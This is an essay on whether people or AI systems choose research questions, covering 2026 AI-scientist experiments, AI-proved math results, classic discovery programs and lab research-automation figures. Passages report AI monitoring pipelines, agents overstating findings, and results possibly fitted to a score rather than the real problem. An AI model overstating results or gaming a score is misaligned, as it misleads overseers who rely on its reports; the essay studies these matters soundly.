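Suppose an agent proposes to make code-writing models use less memory. Dozens of teams may be working on the same problem, so the proposal matches human papers well. SnyderBench's graders would judge whether the problem was more important than those behind a leading scholar's best-known papers, and it probably isn't. A good approach, on the other hand, may match no human paper, because there are usually many sound ways to study a problem. Few human papers share a research plan with one another either. An agent with dull questions and good designs could therefore get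 the same results as the agents in IdeaTaste's matching test.

This doesn't explain why the agents' proposals seemed less likely to succeed than the human papers in the expert review. Part of the reason may be the models. SnyderBench found good designs almost only among leading models from 2026, but at least four of IdeaTaste's six models (Llama 4 Scout, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) were small or cheap. Designing a study also requires more invention in machine learning, where the approach is often the new contribution, whereas a political scientist can often apply a well-known method to a new natural experiment. And published papers have an advantage on expected success, because researchers usually drop failed ideas before writing them up.

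### Agents that chose their own hypotheses

Each of these tests required a proposal or supplied a problem. In a larger experiment, agents chose a hypothesis and then carried out the study. Between 19 August and 12 November 2026, 936 AI agents in 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies for alphaXiv, a platform where researchers discuss papers that haven't been peer reviewed. Most of the studies trained or examined fairly small language models. The organisers reported the results in *A Society of AI Scientists*.

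People chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the specific hypotheses, designs and analyses, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*. People also set up the hardware and budgets, but were not supposed to write code, fix errors or edit papers, according to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026). It is uncertain how closely they followed these restrictions because the laboratories reported their own involvement, as CafeF's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) notes.

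The agents covered a similar range of topics to human researchers but added much less to them. In the comparison that Times Higher Education quotes, 89 per cent of human papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting, against 20 per cent of the agents' papers. Two AI judges also scored 202 of the agents' papers and comparable human ones, with authorship hidden. A report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, gives the average scores out of ten.

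| Quality | Agents' papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims that fit the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The LLM judges rated novelty and significance from the text alone, and no human specialist confirmed their ratings. Any bias they have towards machine-written text should help the agents, so it is unlikely to explain the human lead in novelty. That lead is surprisingly small given the large difference in new concepts, and judges who give nearly everything a seven may not be very sensitive to novelty.

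The high scores for rigour are harder to trust. According to CafeF, rerunning the code to check important criticisms reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. The organisers also found that when reviews relied on the text alone, agents often overstated their findings and overlooked errors in the code.

The organisers conclude that original scientific questions still depend on human researchers. They report that agents without human direction clustered around small models and slight variations on existing benchmarks. This is a weakness in the studies, but the agents may not have been its only cause. Most of their experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, on hardware and budgets that people had set, and each agent typically led a single study. Licklider noticed in 1957 that his choice of problems depended to an embarrassing degree on what was feasible. A doctoral student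 with one small model and a few weeks might also settle for a new version of an old benchmark. The human papers came from ordinary research, where people had no reason to keep to the agents' themes, hardware or deadline. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the clustering came from the agents' lack of imagination and how much from the limits that people placed on them.

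## Who poses the problems in mathematics

Mathematicians can state a problem so exactly that it stays the same for generations. Bernhard Riemann published his hypothesis about the prime numbers in 1859, and mathematicians have worked on the same question ever since. In the sciences where researchers have tested AI's choice of questions, the question usually changes as the study develops. Mathematics is therefore the best place to see what remains of the human role in Licklider's division of labor once machines can find the answers.

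In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the statement is separate from the proof and comes before it. The computer checks every step of the proof, but it can't check that the statement is the problem mathematicians had in mind, so someone has to read the statement and confirm that.

### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written about open problems, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, so it published manuscripts on about 9 per cent of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 per cent of the families and special cases for another 27 per cent.

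OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model. If OpenAI's account is right, its staff did very little between choosing a problem and receiving a proof.

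They did choose the problems, though, and then chose among the answers. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the announcement of the release, doesn't say who drew up the list of 4,000 problems or by what rule. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the manuscripts as the results the company judged significant enough to publish. Without the full list, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model solved the important problems or mostly the easy ones.

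The company's needs may have shaped the list. Unsolved problems make good training material because a computer can verify the answers, and Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* mentions speculation that the manuscripts were a by-product of training. If so, the company may have chosen some problems because a machine could check their solutions, whether or not any mathematician wanted the answers.

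About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

One of the most surprising results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis (RH) is that all the zeros in question have real part 1/2. The model's proof shows that none has a real part above 7/8. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function, which leaves little room for it to differ from the intended claim, and somebody outside OpenAI has repeated the check. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank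 Calegari, who called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". Choosing a problem well requires judging what can be proved as well as what matters, and in this case experts misjudged what could be proved.

### The choice of Navier–Stokes

A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The question is whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. The official wording has four versions. The task in A and B is to prove that flows stay smooth, and in C and D it is to prove that they can break down, possibly under a smooth outside force.

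*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI staff chose the problem. On 1 September they heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, so they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. They gave different groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes question. About 100 agents then solved a related problem in which the fluid has no viscosity. The staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the new solution. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and proved versions C and D some 88 hours after the first agents started.

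People made these choices, but they had help. They took the rumour as a sign that a Millennium problem was within reach, and the agents' success with the simpler fluid pointed them to a particular one. A program could have followed the same rule of moving on to the problem most similar to the one it had just solved.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on a related problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleges in Scientific American that OpenAI concentrated on outside forces, an often-ignored part of the problem, only after it learned of the pair's work. If he is right, the most valuable thing OpenAI learned from the rumour of that work was which question to ask. OpenAI says that it assigned all four versions of the problem and saw none of the pair's work before they published it.

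Lean accepts OpenAI's proof. But in October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean version doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the problem is probably with the paper's account of it.

Other claims followed, and by late November people had checked them to different degrees. OpenAI announced on 26 October that a model had proved half of another Millennium problem, which asks whether the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists confirmed two weeks later that the Lean statement matched the problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand"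 the 1,147-page written proof.

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He had chosen the approach, and Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes him as saying that Claude then "far outpaced me". That article says that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the Lean statement correctly expresses the hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, published three days earlier, says that Lean specialists had certified the proof. Both could be true if the specialists certified only that the code runs. The same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed that a fluid can break down with no outside force, but that proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not released.

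### Sixty-eight favourites

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. They vary enormously in importance. Bloom has complained that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. Some problems listed as open had already been solved. When an OpenAI manager claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

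For a fairer test, the research institute Epoch AI asked Bloom to pick his favourites from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom describe in *FrontierMath Erdős* how Bloom chose 68. Each problem's solution, if found by a person, had to deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. Solving one problem was not supposed to give away the solution to another.

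Bloom calls his list of 68 Erdős problems "a very personal and subjective judgement". Seven concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers where no two pairs have the same sum), a favourite subject of both Bloom and Erdős. Erdős offered cash prizes that reflected how important or difficult he thought a problem was, but Bloom included many problems with no prize and left out some with large ones. Where Erdős's wording allowed several questions, Bloom picked the one that best captured its spirit.

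People settled the Lean statements before any model attempted them, so a proof of a slightly different statement doesn't count. Each of five models had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent and the others solved none. Bloom's judgement of what was hard and interesting was good enough to make a demanding test in August. But by 29 October, less than three months later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed a quarter of the problems (17 of 68) as solved, many of them in OpenAI's October release.

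### AM and its scores for interest

None of these models had to find a problem. Programs that do so have existed for about fifty years. The best known is AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote for his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford. AM started with 115 elementary concepts, such as sets and equality, and about 250 rules of thumb for making new concepts and rating how interesting they were. It built concepts, searched for examples, detected patterns and selected what to explore next, but it couldn't prove anything.

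AM kept a list of possible tasks and always took the one with the highest priority. Each task involved an activity (such as finding examples), a part of a concept to work on, and the concept itself. Each of these had a worth of up to 1,000, and the rules attached reasons to the task, with ratings of their own. Lenat's formula was

priority = √(sum of the squared ratings of the reasons) × (0.2 × worth of activity + 0.3 × worth of part + 0.5 × worth of concept)

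with the ratings scaled so that the first factor couldn't exceed 1. In an invented example, AM considers looking for more prime numbers. The activity is worth 600, the part 700 and the concept 800, so the second factor is 120 + 210 + 400 = 730. Two reasons with ratings of 0.3 and 0.4 make the first factor 0.5, and the task's priority is 365.

The rules changed these worths as AM ran. One rule favoured a concept with a few examples over one with none or very many. Another favoured examining extreme cases, which led AM from the divisors of a number to the numbers with very few divisors, and so to the primes. AM then conjectured that every number is a product of primes in exactly one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Euclid had laid the groundwork for the first conjecture, and the second is Goldbach's conjecture of 1742. AM also examined numbers with unusually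 many divisors. Lenat thought this idea was new until he learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied such numbers in 1915.

Lenat also tried giving every starting concept the same worth. AM still made mostly the same discoveries, but only after long stretches of aimless exploration. Equal weights had worked rather better for Dawes.

Two criticisms of AM appeared in 1984. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna compared Lenat's descriptions with the program and found that some impressive steps depended on special-purpose code that the general account didn't explain. Lenat himself, writing with John Seely Brown, argued that AM worked largely because of Lisp, the language he wrote it in. AM stored concepts as short Lisp programs and made new ones by changing the code. Lisp's test for whether two lists are equal compares their first items and then the rest. If AM deleted the comparison of first items,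 the test checked only whether the lists were the same length, which leads directly to the idea of number. In a language less close to mathematics, most such small changes would have produced nonsense.

Lenat also helped by interpreting the output. AM had a definition for "numbers with exactly two divisors", and Lenat, watching the run, recognised it and named it "primes". By his own count, only about two dozen of the nearly 200 concepts AM built were real successes. A reader who already knows number theory picks those out at once and forgets the rest. Nobody could rely on such knowledge to judge concepts that were new to mathematicians, and AM's ratings of interest would have mattered most there.

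### Conjectures that people bothered to prove

Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston avoided much of this difficulty by sending his program's conjectures to other mathematicians. From the mid-1980s, the program, Graffiti, proposed inequalities about graphs, which are collections of points with links between some of them. It compared measurements across stored example graphs and conjectured relations that held for all the examples.

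One conjecture produced by the computer program Graffiti was that the average distance between two points in a network, counted in links, is never more than the independence number, the size of the largest set of points with no links among them. Fan Chung proved it in 1988. Erdős, whose own problems machines now attempt, disproved another of Graffiti's conjectures that year with János Pach and Joel Spencer.

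Fajtlowicz later gave Graffiti a simple test for dull conjectures, the Dalmatian heuristic. The program keeps a conjecture only if it is stronger for at least one stored graph than every conjecture already kept. The table illustrates this with three small graphs. A graph's radius is the smallest number of links within which some point can reach all the others.

| Graph | Average distance | Radius | Independence number |
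|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three points in a row | 1.33 | 1 | 2 |
| Four points in a row | 1.67 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the program already has the conjecture that the independence number is at least the average distance. It then tests whether to add the conjecture that the independence number is at least the radius. For four points in a row, this gives a lower bound of 2 instead of 1.67, so the program keeps it. Next it tests the conjecture that the independence number is at least the average distance minus 1. This is true of every connected graph but always weaker than the first conjecture, so the program discards it.

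TxGraffiti, Randy Davila's successor to Graffiti, has also produced a conjecture for mathematicians to prove. It concerns graphs in which every point has the same nonzero number of links. In such a graph, the independence number, which is the most points that can be chosen with no two linked, is never more than the most links that can be chosen with no two sharing a point. Davila proved this with Yair Caro and Ryan Pepper.

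Language models can now produce conjectures in bulk. In 2025, Naoto Onda and colleagues described LeanConjecturer, which used 40 files from Lean's mathematical library to generate 12,289 conjectures. Of these, 3,776 were correctly formed and too hard for one of Lean's simple automatic provers. The developers used conjectures from the system as exercises for training another model to prove theorems, which didn't require anyone to be interested in the answers.

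### True, dull and fruitful

Producing candidate conjectures takes almost no judgement. A program given 50 measurements of a graph can write down 61,250 statements of the form "this measurement is at most the sum of those two", excluding the obvious ones where the first measurement also appears in the sum. Checking them against stored examples will quickly eliminate most of them. Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that anyone could form new combinations of mathematical ideas but most would be of no interest, and concluded that invention is "discernment, choice".

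The Dalmatian test removes statements that add nothing to the others, but a statement can add something and still be dull. G. H. Hardy gave an example in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940). Apart from numbers that end in zero or read the same both ways, 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of themselves written backwards (8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089). This is slightly surprising, but no other mathematics follows from it.

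Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Carl Friedrich Gauss wrote in 1816 that it had little interest for him, because he could easily write down many such statements that nobody could prove or refute. But attempts to prove it helped to create algebraic number theory, and Andrew Wiles's proof in the 1990s established a deep link between two distant areas of mathematics.

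If Gauss could misjudge Fermat's problem, its value wasn't apparent from its wording. A program can reject Hardy's example for depending on base-ten notation. A rule that picks out Fermat's theorem is much harder to find, because the theorem was fruitful through the mathematics people invented while trying to prove it. This difficulty doesn't support the capability claim, since Gauss faced it as much as any machine does.

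AI models have already started to rank problems. Leech and colleagues mention a list of the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI models rated most important, and count 90 for which OpenAI's model has produced a claimed solution. Bloom's selection of 68 problems from 652 would allow a better test of whether people have a special sense for a good problem. Several number theorists and several models could each choose 68 of the same 652 without seeing his list. Two random lists would share about seven. If the models' lists overlapped with the mathematicians' as much as the mathematicians' did with one another, it would be hard to maintain that people have such a sense. The mathematicians' own lists might not overlap much. Bloom writes in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that "mathematical tastes differ widely in the community".

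### Whether the choice will stay with mathematicians

Mathematicians disagreed about the future of their work long before the results of 2026. Timothy Gowers of Cambridge predicted in a 2000 essay that computers would eventually prove theorems better than people, leaving mathematicians to use the machines well and find interesting applications for them, a role close to setting the questions. Doron Zeilberger of Rutgers, who is known for expecting machines to overtake mathematicians altogether, told Quanta Magazine in 2013 that computers would easily do most of what humans do within 20 or 30 years.

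Others have argued about what ought to happen. Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026) made recommendations on "safeguarding our intellectual autonomy" in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, published in March. Ulrike Tillmann, a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, said that mathematics "is, and should always remain, a profoundly human endeavor", according to Gizmodo. That mathematics is a human endeavor is a factual claim, which a machine could one day make false. Her view that it should remain one is closer to the authority claim, and no number of solved problems would refute it.

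Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, described the Millennium problems as "lighthouses" that attract human effort, in remarks quoted by Smithsonian Magazine. In September 2026, after the Navier–Stokes announcement, he warned that a mere rumour of somebody's project could set off a huge AI effort to finish it first. Mathematicians might respond, he wrote, by "no longer sharing any promising research directions with the broader community" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

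Tao's worry applies even if humans choose the problems. A mathematician can pick an excellent problem, mention it to a colleague and lose it within a week to a company with 10,000 agents. She still has the better judgement about what to work on, but now has little reason to share it. If Fermat's problem is any guide, solving problems this quickly could also deprive mathematics of the ideas that people would have developed along the way. Mathematicians therefore have a reason to want a say in which problems companies give their models, even if a model could choose just as well.

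## How AI laboratories divide the work

The companies whose agents attempt mathematicians' problems also use agents in their own research, and they describe the division of labour in nearly the same terms as Licklider did in 1960. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, as of September 2026, people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Much of the rest goes to coding agents, which are language-model programs that write and run code on their own.

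OpenAI doesn't expect the division to last. It aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September and says it now has one, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes such a researcher as a system that could set its own research questions with less human supervision.

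So OpenAI makes only the comparative claim, and is working to make it false. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, comes closer to the authority claim. Kahn quotes him as writing that the core challenge is to automate AI research in a way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". Calling this a challenge implies that research could go on without people.

### What OpenAI hands to its agents

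OpenAI sorted its agents' output from January to August into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning was a very small fraction of the total. This is weak evidence that people do the planning, because OpenAI measured each phase by the amount of text the agents produced. An agent can advise a researcher to drop an experiment in one sentence, while writing the code for that experiment may take thousands of lines.

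In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the rate at which agents finished such tasks on their own rose from 13 to 35 per cent between March and October. For tasks of two to four hours, it rose from 23 to 46 per cent. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI warned that better agents may not explain the whole increase, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If people learned which tasks not to give the agents, the rate would rise even if the agents did not improve.

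The rates also vary widely with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
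| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. These figures don't fit a simple division between human judgement and machine labour, because agents did worst at some of the engineering, which that division assigns to machines. The analytical tasks may have been easier, since researchers chose what to hand over. But a company that delegated work according to the traditional division would get some of it wrong.

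OpenAI also asked its researchers who had thought of the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited only people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers who worked on the later stages of training and on safety monitoring again credited only people. But some who worked on pretraining, the long first stage, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of them credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change, as Infobae reports.

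These recollections come from people with a stake in the answer and could be wrong in either direction. The question may also have no clear answer. The second researcher, for example, chose the problem and had the idea, but he might have abandoned it without the agent's suggestion. Researchers told OpenAI that agents still lack research taste, and one said he was better than the agents at telling which ideas deserve attention. According to iXBT, he was not at all sure this would stay true for long.

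### Three levels of work at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, divides work by how much a person has decided before it starts. New employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. With experience, they receive a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. Only the most senior people set the question, by deciding which problems are worth working on, such as what the team should build next quarter.

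Anthropic says that Claude can already handle much of the work once someone supplies a goal. It regularly tests new Claude models by having them make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In Anthropic's most open-ended coding sessions, where nobody could say in advance what the answer would look like, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up from 26 per cent six months earlier, with another copy of Claude deciding what counted as success.

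The essay's best example of research concerns whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score measures how much of the gap a method recovers between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. If the weak model scores 60 points and the strong model scores 80 after learning from correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 70 has recovered half the gap.

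Two researchers worked on the problem for about a week and recovered roughly 23 per cent of the gap, which would bring the score in this example to 64.6 points. A team of Claude agents recovered 97 per cent, which would bring it to 79.4. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. They used 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of computing. If each researcher worked a 40-hour week, the agents had ten times as many hours. The comparison therefore shows that the agents could turn more time into a much better result without anyone telling them what to try, but not that they used their time better.

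People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the agents, like the models in *TasteVal*, could check their progress against a score. Anthropic also found that the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents may have found methods that suited the small test better than the problem it was meant to represent. Nobody could have detected this from the score alone, so someone had to ask whether a high score was still worth having.

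### The 129 wrong turns

Anthropic also tested whether Claude can judge what to do next in the middle of an investigation. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher went in an unproductive direction before correcting course. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher chose the better next step.

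Across 129 such moments, Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did so 64 per cent of the time.

Anthropic chose moments when the person was about to go wrong, so even a mediocre adviser would have had a good chance of doing better. A second researcher reading the same session might also have beaten the first 64 per cent of the time. Nobody ran that comparison, which would have shown whether the models had better judgement than people or just had a weak choice to beat. Anthropic also tested the models on 127 other moments when the person's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

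These two results allow a rough estimate of how the models would do overall. If researchers go astray at a share *w* of all such moments, a model wins this often:

overall rate = 0.64 × w + 0.20 × (1 − w)

This reaches 50 per cent when w is about 0.68, so on these figures Mythos Preview would be the better guide overall only if researchers were making a wrong turn at more than two thirds of the moments. The estimate uses 20 per cent as Mythos Preview's own rate, although Anthropic gives that figure for the models together. Researchers also don't know when they are about to make a wrong turn, so they can't take the model's advice only then.

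The judge may also have been biased, because LLM judges may favour models from their own family. The results on the 127 strong moves suggest that it did not always prefer Claude, but a smaller bias could remain. The judge saw the end of the session, so it knew where the researcher's step had led, but it had to guess where the model's step would have led because nobody took it.

The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more trustworthy than either figure alone, because the easy comparison and the judge's bias should affect both models similarly. Anthropic presents the test as a way to track models over time, and it is reasonable for that purpose.

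### What "leads" means

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure comes from a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined internal records of work, such as Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

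Someone who leads a research project usually has a large say in what the project is. Claude can "lead" in Anthropic's sense even when somebody else chose the goal and wrote the prompt. AL4 is therefore close to the second of Anthropic's three levels, where an employee designs an approach to a problem she has been given. The index could rise from 26 to 100 per cent without Claude choosing any of the problems. At AL5, an AI system would identify the problem, work out what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use. Anthropic found no area of its work at that level.

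The companies produced all these figures about themselves, and both gain if investors believe their models are speeding up research. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who found "some marketing" in Anthropic's June essay as well as "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

Outside case studies are rarer and less flattering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

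Two cases can't establish a success rate, and researchers who have already answered a question may be hard to please with a different answer. But people had supplied the question here too, so the agents fell short at work that Anthropic's essay treats as largely within Claude's abilities. The agents that recovered 97 per cent of the gap had a score to aim at, whereas in the case studies experts made a qualitative judgement about whether the research was good. An agent can run a thousand experiments against a score, but it may get an expert's verdict only once, at the end.

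### Faster progress without taste

Anthropic considers the objection that choosing problems matters most, so models that can't do it can't drive progress. It replies that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress, it argues, comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and models are good at that. Even if Claude never acquires taste, people could spend most of their time setting direction, which is a small share of the work, and leave the rest to Claude. Anthropic concludes that progress would still undergo "compounding acceleration".

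How much faster it could get depends on how much of the work people must still do. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic also cites, gives the answer:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Here h is the share of the original working time that still needs a person, and s is how many times faster everything else becomes.

| Share that still needs a person | Everything else 10 times faster | Everything else instant |
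|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |

The first part of Anthropic's argument is right. People can keep setting all the direction while the work as a whole goes several times faster. The word "compounding" is harder to defend, because each row has a limit that better agents can approach but never pass. Progress can keep accelerating only if the human share keeps shrinking, which means either machines take over some of the judging or people judge less carefully.

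Taste also matters because computing power is limited, which the formula leaves out. Suppose one in five of a researcher's experiments leads to an improvement, and only one in 20 of an agent's does. If the agent runs ten times as many experiments, it finds two and a half times as many improvements. But if the company has computing power for only the same number, the agent finds a quarter as many. Agents can make up for poor taste by running more experiments only when they have enough computing power. OpenAI expects that computing power may become a greater constraint as other constraints disappear, and Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste by how much chip time it saves.

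Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, calculated how much such an increase would raise a researcher's total output, given that coding is only part of the job. If the new code is as good as the old, total output more than doubles in every model of it he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

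METR then spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff, and published its findings in November. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause and, with much uncertainty, attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them and made few contributions entirely on its own. One conclusion, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised it in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself.

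This is the best evidence for Anthropic's argument, because progress roughly doubled in speed while people still supplied the direction. It also suggests that individual productivity gains can be much larger than the company's overall gain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight. Even if they were accurate, by Amdahl's law the company would move only 1.9 times as fast if about half of what determines its pace had not sped up at all.

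METR's estimate has limits. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other tasks, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. McCandlish defended the removal by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers speed up too. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check how METR assessed the most obvious candidate, the time people need to review what the machines produce.

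### Steering more work than anyone can read

iXBT reported that by October, an OpenAI researcher's agents did an average of about 46 hours of work per day, or 5.7 eight-hour days. A researcher who spent eight hours a day only checking that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it. More than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks for no clear reason, then admitted having "no idea what I've been up to anymore".

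Anthropic says that human review of code has already become a bottleneck, and that its staff have more new ideas and projects than they can pursue. Claude now does some of the reviewing. It reads every proposed change to the company's code, and a retrospective analysis found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that people had missed and that later caused incidents on Anthropic's website.

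Machines also select which of their actions people review. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. One monitor checks each action before it happens, and another reviews the records afterwards. The second flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases (one in 2,000) reach a person, according to Mint. People make the final decision in those cases, and the monitors' standards determine the outcome of the rest.

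People can still make the largest decisions without reading much. In August, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and restricted it to more secure research environments, which didn't require anyone to read the agents' work. Over the next week, the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. The restriction quickly cut that line of work, but it didn't slow research as a whole, because increased use of other models offset about 85 per cent of the fall. OpenAI thinks that researchers probably just moved some of their experiments to models without the restrictions.

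The smaller choices are harder to control. Suppose a researcher leaves 16 agents running overnight, and each tries 20 experiments. In the morning they report the three best results, and she picks one to pursue. She has set the goal and made the final choice, but the agents have rejected 317 experiments by a standard she may never have seen. If one of those gave a strange result that she would have chosen to investigate instead, she won't know that she missed a better question.

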